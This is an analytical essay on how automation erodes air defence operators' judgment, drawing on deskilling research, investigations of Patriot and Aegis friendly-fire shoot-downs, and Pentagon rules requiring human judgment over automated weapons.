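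1. Designers automate a process partly because they consider operators unreliable. They leave people the tasks that they can't work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires knowledge of how the process behaves. People build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it quickly only if they use it often.
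3. The machine now does the ordinary work that used to provide this practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one.
4. The operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than average.

The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to intervene at once in an automated process must act on very little information. This can happen even to a highly skilled operator, and a refresher course won't solve it. Hawley took the general's phrase "one minute of panic" to mean a Patriot crew in this position, scrambling to work out what was going on.

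Asking a supervisor for help may not solve the problem either, because, as Bainbridge pointed out, a supervisor who hasn't practised will be no better at taking over than the operator. In a Patriot battalion, a puzzled battery crew would ask the tactical director for advice, but the tactical director has been monitoring automation too.

Monitoring is hard in itself. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. And if the computer decides faster than a person can, using more information, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. For example, a tactical control officer can't recalculate a track's speed and path in a few seconds, but can ask whether a ballistic missile is likely to be coming from that direction.

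Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the early 1980s were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Hawley and colleagues repeated the warning for air defence in 2005. Some of the first Patriot operators could have learned on Hawk, an older and slightly less automated missile system, but today's recruits start on Patriot. They may never acquire the skill, so "erosion" only partly describes the problem.

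Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and did not measure how operators' skills changed over time. The paper therefore gives good reasons to expect a loss of skill but no estimate of its size.

### Klein's three routes

The psychologist Gary Klein later described three ways in which "smart" technology can make people worse at making decisions, and Hawley and colleagues applied them to air defence in 2006.

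Automation can disable skilled people's expertise by filtering out information they would have used. It can slow learning, because newcomers who never see that information can't learn which signs go with which situations. It can also teach passive habits. People who receive ready-made answers become reluctant to look for answers themselves or work around a problem, which makes it harder for them to become experts later.

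Suppose radar interference produces a false track, and the screen shows it with the same neat symbol as a real missile. A veteran who could have recognised the interference in the raw radar data still has that skill but can't use it. A new operator sees only the symbol and never learns what interference looks like. An operator with passive habits could call up more data about the track but doesn't think to do so.

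A better display would help the veteran immediately, but the other two operators would also need training. Hawley and colleagues left it to future research to determine whether trainees should first learn the job on less automated equipment, where they could progress from simple tasks to harder ones. An automated system often allows no such progression because it does either all of a task or none of it.

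They also warned that trainers can turn the unexpected into routine. If every course includes the same famous computer error, soldiers learn to spot that error and may treat it as a solved problem instead of an example of what else could go wrong.

Automation may weaken teamwork in a similar way. When the computer does more of the work, crew members have fewer reasons to talk to each other, and Hawley and colleagues suggest they can lose the ability to coordinate before they need it. None of this work measured Klein's effects in Patriot crews. The best measurements come from aviation and medicine.

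### Airline pilots without their automation

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, including 623 in the past year, mostly in highly automated aircraft. During the test, they flew with different amounts of automation while a second pilot carried out their orders but gave no advice.

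The pilots could still fly by hand. As they approached the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in one of 48 cases with the autopilot on and five of 48 with it off, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Partial automation can evidently be harder to work with than very little. When the pilots had to break off a landing and climb away, flying by hand with a display that showed them how to move the controls, they missed their target speed in 12 of 32 cases. Oddly, they missed it in only two without the display.

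The pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe height. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. Nearly all could still work the older radio navigation equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next.

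The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but 12 kept following it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. The airspeed fault was especially hard because no instrument showed the true speed.

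The altimeter result is perhaps the most worrying for air defence. A Patriot crew might likewise notice that a track looks odd, say so, and still fail to stop the engagement. An exercise that tests only whether operators notice a problem would miss this failure.

During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they flew with the least automation. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they don't. If so, two operators could work the same shifts but get different amounts of practice.

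The correlation doesn't prove this, since people who are easily distracted may simply be worse navigators. The study also had no comparison group and no scores from before the pilots began using automation. Some loss of skill is still likely, because all the pilots said they had received thorough navigation training early in their careers.

The type of skill is not the only possible reason that manual skill held up better than cognitive skill. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots said they sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, while none practised the older form of navigation. However, a 1971 experiment found a similar pattern in pilots who had not flown for four months. Casner's pilots were flying about 50 hours a month, which suggests that regular flying did little to protect the skills that the flight computer replaced.

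Recent practice made no measurable difference to hand-flying in this small group, but larger studies suggest that it does. Gan and Gan describe a test by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school. A 2010 simulator study also linked recent flying to manual skill. These links may not be entirely causal, because better pilots may choose to practise more, but they are a reason not to rely on career hours.

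Even in civil aviation, which keeps careful records, it can be hard to find out how much real practice pilots get. In 2016, government auditors concluded that the US aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand.

### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

Medicine offers a comparison from before and after automation arrived. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

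The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

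This resembles the situation of a Patriot operator who has to judge a track without being able to trust the computer's label. But the design leaves several other explanations open:

- Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.
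- The largest drops came at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.
- The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Busier doctors might have searched more quickly.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. During the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the original 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors it had already made worse. A change in the patients would also explain why both later rates were lower. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed.

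If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors had probably not forgotten how to find adenomas. They were still doing 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it, and three months is short compared with their average of nearly 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to the software may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That is closer to the passive habits Klein describes than to skill decay. In that case, extra practice without the computer might not be enough unless operators look carefully while they practise.

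Later medical evidence is thin and mixed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence about performance after AI use only in the Polish study. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, describes results from Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal". Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors.

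If that result holds up, it counts against Klein's claim that automation slows learning, at least for this kind of tool. The software works a little like a coach, drawing the trainee's attention to a spot of tissue that the trainee can then examine. Patriot's computer also points things out, but the operator often can't check whether it is right.

### Better tools, weaker reserves

In a recent paper on AI, Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show that an organisation may let such a skill fade even if its managers fully understand the risk. The organisation in the model uses an automated checker to find errors and decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find them too. When the checker improves, human skill prevents fewer additional errors on an ordinary day, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill.

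They worked through an example with different checkers:

| | Errors found while the checker works | Errors found when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative checker | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative checker | 99.3% | 21.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation stops paying for routine practice. Its results are better on nearly every day but much worse on the day the checker fails. It then starts retraining at once, and the gap shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods of the model, but a Patriot crew under attack has no time to retrain.

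The figures come from assumed values, so they don't predict how any real crew would perform. The model also assumes that people know when the checker has failed, but Patriot can mislabel a track without warning. The crew must then first realise that there is something to check.

Gan and Gan also calculate that staff with weak skills catch more errors if they become more suspicious. When the checker first fails, they catch 21.5 per cent of errors if they raise false alarms on 5 per cent of correct items, and 50.6 per cent if they raise them on 20 per cent. In air defence, a false alarm means stopping a correct engagement, which may let a missile through. Commanders can order a poorly practised crew to doubt the computer more often, but the crew will then stop more correct engagements.

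Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human help) weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users get fewer chances to gather evidence and question it, and they develop "approval fatigue", approving so many requests that they stop paying attention. An officer running Patriot in semi-automatic mode could likewise start approving recommendations without scrutiny after a long run of correct ones.

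This position paper draws on other people's research and includes no test of supervisors over time. The comparison with Patriot is also imperfect, because people who supervise AI agents often have too many decisions to make, while air defence crews usually have too few.

### When less skill may be enough

Some lost skills don't matter. Hawley and colleagues accept that a person adds little to a fully predictable task, and Bainbridge held that failures lasting only a few seconds call for a reliable automatic response. Patriot operators don't need to be able to steer an interceptor by hand, and preserving that ability would take time from learning to set the system up or question a track's identity.

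Better automation can make up for a worse crew. Suppose a system mislabels 10 of every 1,000 friendly aircraft and a well-practised crew catches eight of the mistakes, so two get through. An improved system mislabels only one, and a crew that has lost the habit of checking misses it. The second arrangement is safer because only one mistake gets through, even though the crew catches none.

But the improved system may achieve its lower error rate only under familiar conditions. If jamming or an unusual flight path pushes its errors back up to 10 in 1,000, the second crew misses all 10. Whether less skilled operators can safely run Patriot therefore depends on how reliable it is in confused conditions, which are also the hardest to reproduce in a test. Hawley wrote in 2017 that operators in tests of new Patriot software still had incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed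 from the script.

Units could sensibly let skills fade where the machine is reliable and any failure would be too fast for a person to correct, while protecting the skills crews need for ambiguous tracks. Gan and Gan add that an organisation doesn't have to keep all the old manual work to preserve the skills it taught. Simulations and other exercises can replace that work if they teach the same skills.

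### Does war provide the practice?

Much of the concern about automation assumes that operators rarely have anything to do. Bainbridge made an exception for plants with frequent alarms, whose operators get plenty of experience controlling and thinking about the process. Crews in Ukraine and the Middle East have faced repeated attacks, so they may have had practice that peacetime crews never got.

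Crews with combat experience have surely learned much about recognising attacks, managing missiles and working under pressure, but it is less clear that they have become better at catching the computer's mistakes. A crew may leave much of an engagement against ballistic missiles to automatic mode. A successful interception confirms that the computer was right, and a crew could go through dozens of attacks without having to overrule it.

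Crews can also stop checking an automated system after it succeeds repeatedly. According to Hawley, the US Army was so pleased with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War that it began to rely too heavily on automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

Today's crews could draw better lessons from combat if units review doubtful tracks after each attack and tell the operators what the objects turned out to be. No public study appears to have compared crews' judgment before and after heavy combat use, so it remains a reasonable guess that wartime practice helps.

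## What part did inexperience play in real shoot-downs?

When an air defence crew destroys a friendly aircraft, investigators reconstruct what the operators saw, believed and did. They rarely do this after a successful engagement. Their reports are the best public evidence of how crews fail in combat, but the reports cover only a handful of cases, and faulty equipment, poor planning or permissive rules also contributed to most of them.

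Two shoot-downs during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003 shaped the debate about Patriot. By Hawley's count, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were successful against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

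The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a track marked as an anti-radiation missile appeared on its screen, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, an electronic signal that equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and it fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

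The RAF board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. The last column of this table is inferred from its findings, because the board did not ask what a more experienced crew would have done.

| Factor | What went wrong | Could more experience at the console have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was so broad that a descending Tornado fitted it | Yes, if the crew had doubted the label |
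| Rules of engagement | They let a crew fire in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that fitted the definition | A little |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice on false alarms | Only if it had included false alarms |
| Battery working alone | Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | A little |
| Patriot's IFF codes | The battery lacked the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used | A little, if the crew had pressed for them |
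| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | No |
| Air routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries | No |
| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | No |

The board concluded that a reply from the Tornado to Patriot's encrypted challenge would have prevented the shot, because the computer would not have classified the aircraft as a missile. The navigator had checked the IFF switches at the right times. The most likely explanation for the missing reply was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. If so, the missing unencrypted codes may have made no difference, since the Tornado might not have answered an unencrypted challenge either.

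The Patriot crew could still have avoided the mistake by waiting, because the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But a real missile could have destroyed the radar and killed the crew while they waited, and their training had taught them to shoot early.

The crew could also have recognised that the track made little sense as an Iraqi missile. The Tornado was following the published height and speed for returning to base, so an operator who knew those procedures might have asked whether it was a returning aircraft. The board thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made this more likely. The battery had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so even an experienced operator would have had less information than usual.

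The board called the crew "fully trained", but said the training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. Another year of the same drills might only have made the crew quicker to take the same shot. A few dozen practice runs against friendly aircraft with broken transponders would probably have been more useful.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch. They had some units put their launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode. This arrangement was in use on 2 April, less than two weeks later, when interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track.

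The tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries would engage ballistic missiles automatically. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, detected the F/A-18 instead and hit it, killing the pilot.

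Hawley's 2007 review had instead described Patriot as misclassifying the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. In the later account, which is more detailed, the crew would have needed to recognise that nothing was there, rather than that a jet had been mislabelled. That skill depends more on knowing how the radar behaves when other radars are close by.

The confusion over the order was a lapse in mode awareness, which looks more like a lack of practice. A director who had often worked with batteries in automatic mode might have foreseen what the order would do. However, nobody could have had much practice with the new arrangement, because commanders had introduced it only after the Tornado was lost. Experience might even have misled a veteran, if "ready" had always meant a step before the decision to fire.

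The Army's board of inquiry recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the engagement. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and called the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18. The full inquiry is classified, so outsiders can't check what was on the screens in the seconds after the launch.

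As part of the later remedy, engineers added a setting called Weapon Safe, described in Armed Forces Journal, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. It does the same job as putting the launchers on standby, but bringing a launcher to ready no longer also gives permission to fire. This prevents the kind of unintended launch that the tactical director caused, regardless of the operator's experience. It would not have saved the Tornado, because that crew intended to shoot.

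### What the Army inquiry blamed

The Army board that called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training also criticised that training for teaching "rote drills" instead of "the exercise of high-level judgment". This is compatible with the RAF's description of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, because the crew had met an Army standard that the board thought was too low.

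Hawley's remark about inexperienced people in key posts concerned Patriot units in general, so it does not establish that the operators in either incident were beginners. Neither his accounts nor the RAF summary gives the console time of anyone involved. Without those figures, nobody can say whether these crews were less experienced than the ones that fired correctly at ballistic missiles in the same weeks.

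Hawley's team tried to explain how the Army had got into a position where such accidents were, in its view, almost inevitable. In 2004 the team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. It traced the accidents back through a series of earlier decisions:

1. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left operators to handle the rest, without working out what that would involve or whether people could do it.
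2. Operational tests showed that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the warnings did not reach the people who wrote the training and tactics.
3. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Patriot community came to prize "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".
4. Trainers taught air battles much as they taught setting up the equipment, as a routine to master. Crews that were good at the routine believed they were ready for combat.
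5. The Army then put inexperienced people in key posts in the control stations.

Only the last of these is about experience in the ordinary sense. The fourth concerns what crews had practised, and the first three would have affected both veterans and newcomers. More years in that culture might even have made operators trust the machine more, unless they had seen it fail. The inquiry's criticism of training is therefore better supported than the claim that longer-serving crews would have prevented the losses.

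The list is a plausible explanation based on documents and interviews, with no estimate of how much each cause contributed. It comes from a laboratory that studies how people work with equipment, whose members might be expected to find human causes. But Hawley's team was careful not to put much blame on the operators, who had done what the Army trained them to do. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, separately made similar recommendations, calling for operators to have more control over engagements and to train on confusing scenarios with surprises.

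### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. One missile hit a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The cruiser also targeted a third but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

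The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reported that investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that the captain had low situation awareness and that the team in the ship's combat information centre could not help the captain regain it. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the captain decided to fire based on a false picture of the situation.

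The investigators put much of the blame on how little the cruiser Gettysburg had worked with the rest of its group. The ship was in charge of the group's air defence, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Over the deployment, the cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. Gettysburg reached the Red Sea three days before the shooting and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen.

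The ships had also trained together only briefly. One official on the strike group's staff wished they had sailed together for more than two days before deploying. The official told investigators that they never had time to find out that something did not work and try another way, and instead had to "move down the list".

These findings are about a different kind of inexperience from the one usually discussed in Patriot units. The sailors in the combat information centre may have known one another well, but they lacked practice with the carrier's staff and aircrews, who knew where the friendly jets were. Gettysburg had been back with the group for three days, a situation similar to that of the airline crews that had accidents on their first day together. This is only one case, though, and the cruiser had other problems that night.

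The most serious problems were in the equipment that should have shown which aircraft were friendly. Link 16, the data network that lets ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a history of intermittent faults. People on watch did not know it was not working properly, because nobody had passed the reports on as they should have. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar plane overhead also had radar trouble.

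Observers aboard Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so the two F/A-18s appeared as "unknown". The crew expected any friendly aircraft to show up as friendly. As with the Tornado, the lack of a friendly signal helped make an aircraft look hostile. Experience could have helped if it had taught the operators how often the signal failed, but they could not properly allow for a fault that nobody had told them about.

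Navy officials told TWZ that the IFF fault also affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in the Aegis system. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. It evidently thought that both the software and crew training needed improvement, but the spending and the number of initiatives don't show how much each contributed to the incident.

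The investigation criticised the skill of the people on watch, citing "deficient unit and force watchstander proficiency", which means that the weakness extended beyond Gettysburg. Breaking Defense reports that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also blames a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong.

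Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* suggests what this may have meant. Its author, Kevin Eyer, is a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. He wrote that one operator had received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, but that the ship then lost the track and mislabelled the jet when it reappeared. Another operator reportedly recognised the jet's radar and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the computer. A spoken report might have stopped the launch. These details are uncertain because Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the investigation came out, although the Navy later confirmed the IFF problems and the reduced radar coverage.

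If Eyer is right, some of the crew were skilled enough to identify the jet, but what they knew didn't reach the captain. More skilled sailors would not have solved that problem unless they were also more willing to interrupt. Years of service can help, since junior sailors may find it harder to contradict a captain, but so can training that makes interruption normal.

There is less public evidence about staffing. A senior official told Breaking Defense that the Navy had 18,000 unfilled posts at sea. *Is carrier Wi-Fi distracting sailors?* (Seck, 2025) lists fatigue and undermanning among the problems that investigators found across four accidents on the Truman deployment. Neither report connects a staff shortage to Gettysburg's watch that night. The available accounts also omit how long each person on watch had held the job.

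The failure continued after the first launch. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain on the strike group's staff gave no order to cease fire. George Wikoff, the admiral who signed off on the investigation, admitted that he had misjudged how much risk had built up from the state of the equipment and the group's lack of proficiency. Some of the most experienced officers in the fleet were responsible for judging that risk.

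### USS Vincennes

An older case shows the limits of training and long service more clearly. In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain had more than 20 years of service, and the crew had trained for the Gulf before deploying.

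The Navy's inquiry found that the Vincennes's system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while people in the combat information centre reported that it was descending towards them. Under stress, they misread or misreported correct information, apparently because they expected an attack. This differs from the Patriot errors in 2003, when people believed a computer that was wrong. Training the Vincennes crew only to be more suspicious of its computer would not have made the mistake less likely.

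According to Hawley and Mares, the Navy found in its research after the accident that good decisions depend above all on situation awareness, which requires deep technical and tactical knowledge. It also concluded that Aegis operators needed to practise adapting to situations their routine drills did not cover. Hawley and Mares infer that marginally skilled operators can't develop the necessary awareness, however good their equipment.

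That may well be true, but even highly skilled operators may not always have it. The crew of Vincennes was trained and had an experienced captain, yet lost it during a fight. The crew of Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, made a similar mistake 36 years later, long after the Navy had drawn lessons from Vincennes. From these two accidents alone, we can't tell whether those lessons prevented other shoot-downs in between or the Navy didn't apply them well enough.

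Simulators can't fully solve this problem. Hawley points out that the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to intervene are also the hardest to recreate in training. Even an exercise with a false track, a failed radio and several attackers can't easily make a crew believe that the next missile will kill them.

### The losses over Kuwait

On the night of 1 March 2026, US time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. The next day, CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

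Kuwait operates Patriot, so the statement seemed to describe another failure by a ground crew. Two days later, the *Wall Street Journal* cited three sources familiar with early reports of the incident, who said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets. TWZ said in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) that it could not independently confirm this. Both accounts could be true, because a country's air defences include its fighters.

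By early December 2026, neither Kuwait nor the United States appeared to have published final findings on the downing of the three F-15Es. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* notes that later reports suggest ground-based air defences were not responsible. Unless an investigation shows otherwise, these losses can't count as evidence about the crews of systems such as Patriot.

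The same applies to an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary assessment that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Both cases show how easily people misidentify aircraft during a mixed missile and drone attack, even when no ground crew is involved.

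### What can a few accidents prove?

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft. That percentage is very uncertain because there were so few engagements. If each one carried the same independent risk, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The percentage also leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews correctly left alone, so it doesn't measure how likely a Patriot battery was to shoot down a friendly jet that flew past it.

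A more serious difficulty is that investigators study the bad engagements that happened and seldom hear about those that a crew prevented. Suppose that, over several years, experienced crews and new crews each shoot down two friendly aircraft. The full record might look like this:

| | Friendly aircraft the computer labels hostile | Mistakes the crew catches | Shoot-downs | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
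| Experienced crews | 100 | 98 | 2 | 2% |
| New crews | 20 | 18 | 2 | 10% |

In this invented example, new crews are five times as likely to miss an error, but the accident reports would show no difference between new and experienced crews. Different numbers could just as easily have given the opposite result. Commanders may also give experienced crews the busiest sectors, which would expose those crews to more errors and make them look worse than they are.

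Patriot's close calls are mostly missing from the public record. Hawley does not say how many were reported from 1991 or what prevented the shots. Gettysburg's third target may be another close call. If someone on the cruiser recognised the jet and stopped the launch, that decision would be very useful to study, but if the crew ran out of time, the incident would not be evidence about skill. It is unclear from press accounts of the investigation which of these happened.

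Investigators also tend to find more causes than they can weigh. A British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the Tornado's loss. Each factor on the RAF board's list helped to make the accident possible, but other Patriot crews had much the same training and fired only at ballistic missiles. Training therefore can't explain by itself why this battery shot down the Tornado. The faulty IFF and the missing communications equipment do more to explain that. Poor training may still have raised the risk in every battery by making it more likely that a combination of faults would end in a launch.

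Knowing the outcome affects the search for causes too. Once an aircraft is lost, investigators look for inexperience, missed warnings and poor communication, and they can find some of each in almost any unit. They rarely look as closely at crews that performed well. To learn whether these weaknesses cause accidents, they would have to look for them in both groups of crews.

Hawley's 1992 warning about automatic mode is stronger evidence than an explanation written afterwards. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that his paper had "predicted everything that happened". However, the warning gave no date or rate, which makes it hard to prove wrong. It also concerned automation and preparation in general, and did not estimate how much experience would help.

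Hawley now describes such incidents as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system will eventually produce as its parts interact in unexpected ways. If he is right, better crews can make these accidents rarer but can't prevent them all. The investigated cases had many causes, which fits this view but also fits the simpler view that the organisations involved were careless.

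Before 2003, many Patriot users believed that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. The shoot-down of one Tornado proved them wrong and showed that a fully trained crew, with a minute to decide, could follow the rules and kill two of its allies. But estimating how much safer an experienced crew would have been requires cases in which someone knows what every track really was, including the ones the crew handled correctly. Operational tests can provide such cases, but Hawley does not report how often errors like those of 2003 occurred in tests of later Patriot software, or which crews caught them.

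## Does certification show that a crew can exercise meaningful judgment?

A commander knows whether a crew is certified but, outside a controlled test, rarely knows how often the crew would catch the computer's mistakes. Governments that promise human judgment over automated weapons rely heavily on certification and similar records.

### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on automated weapons is Directive 3000.09. The current edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase comes from the 2012 edition (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*), and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify it. The 2023 glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "target selection", but not "human judgment"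 or "appropriate levels".

The directive doesn't name Patriot or Aegis. By its definitions, Patriot in automatic mode looks like an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", which can select and attack targets by itself but lets an operator intervene before damage becomes unacceptable. In semi-automatic mode it looks like a semi-autonomous weapon. In both cases the armed services must certify that operators "have been trained" to exercise appropriate judgment and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the automation can and can't do in realistic conditions.

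A new autonomous weapon normally faces a stricter check. Before it enters service, three senior officials must verify that the training, displays and tactics have been shown to allow appropriate judgment. But this review doesn't apply to operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or saturation attacks, which is much of what Patriot and Aegis do. Patriot had also been in service for 28 years when the Pentagon issued the first directive.

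The remaining duty, to certify, concerns training that has already taken place, so an official can fulfil it without showing how well the operators now exercise judgment. The directive sets no maximum age for the training, no minimum console time and no period for which a crew must have worked together. It requires the services to watch for changes in a system's design or surroundings that call for new tests, but it imposes no similar duty when the crew changes.

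The text may soon be out of date. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June 2026, with yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have come out by early December. The passage on the update calls for it to respect the chain of command but does not mention the skill of weapon operators. Another passage calls for a training curriculum on the abilities and limits of AI systems.

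Public debate about the update has mostly concerned other matters. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) is about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego came closer to the question of crews in a letter to the defence secretary, which asked what the Pentagon would do if a rushed revision reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). His office said the letter also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire.

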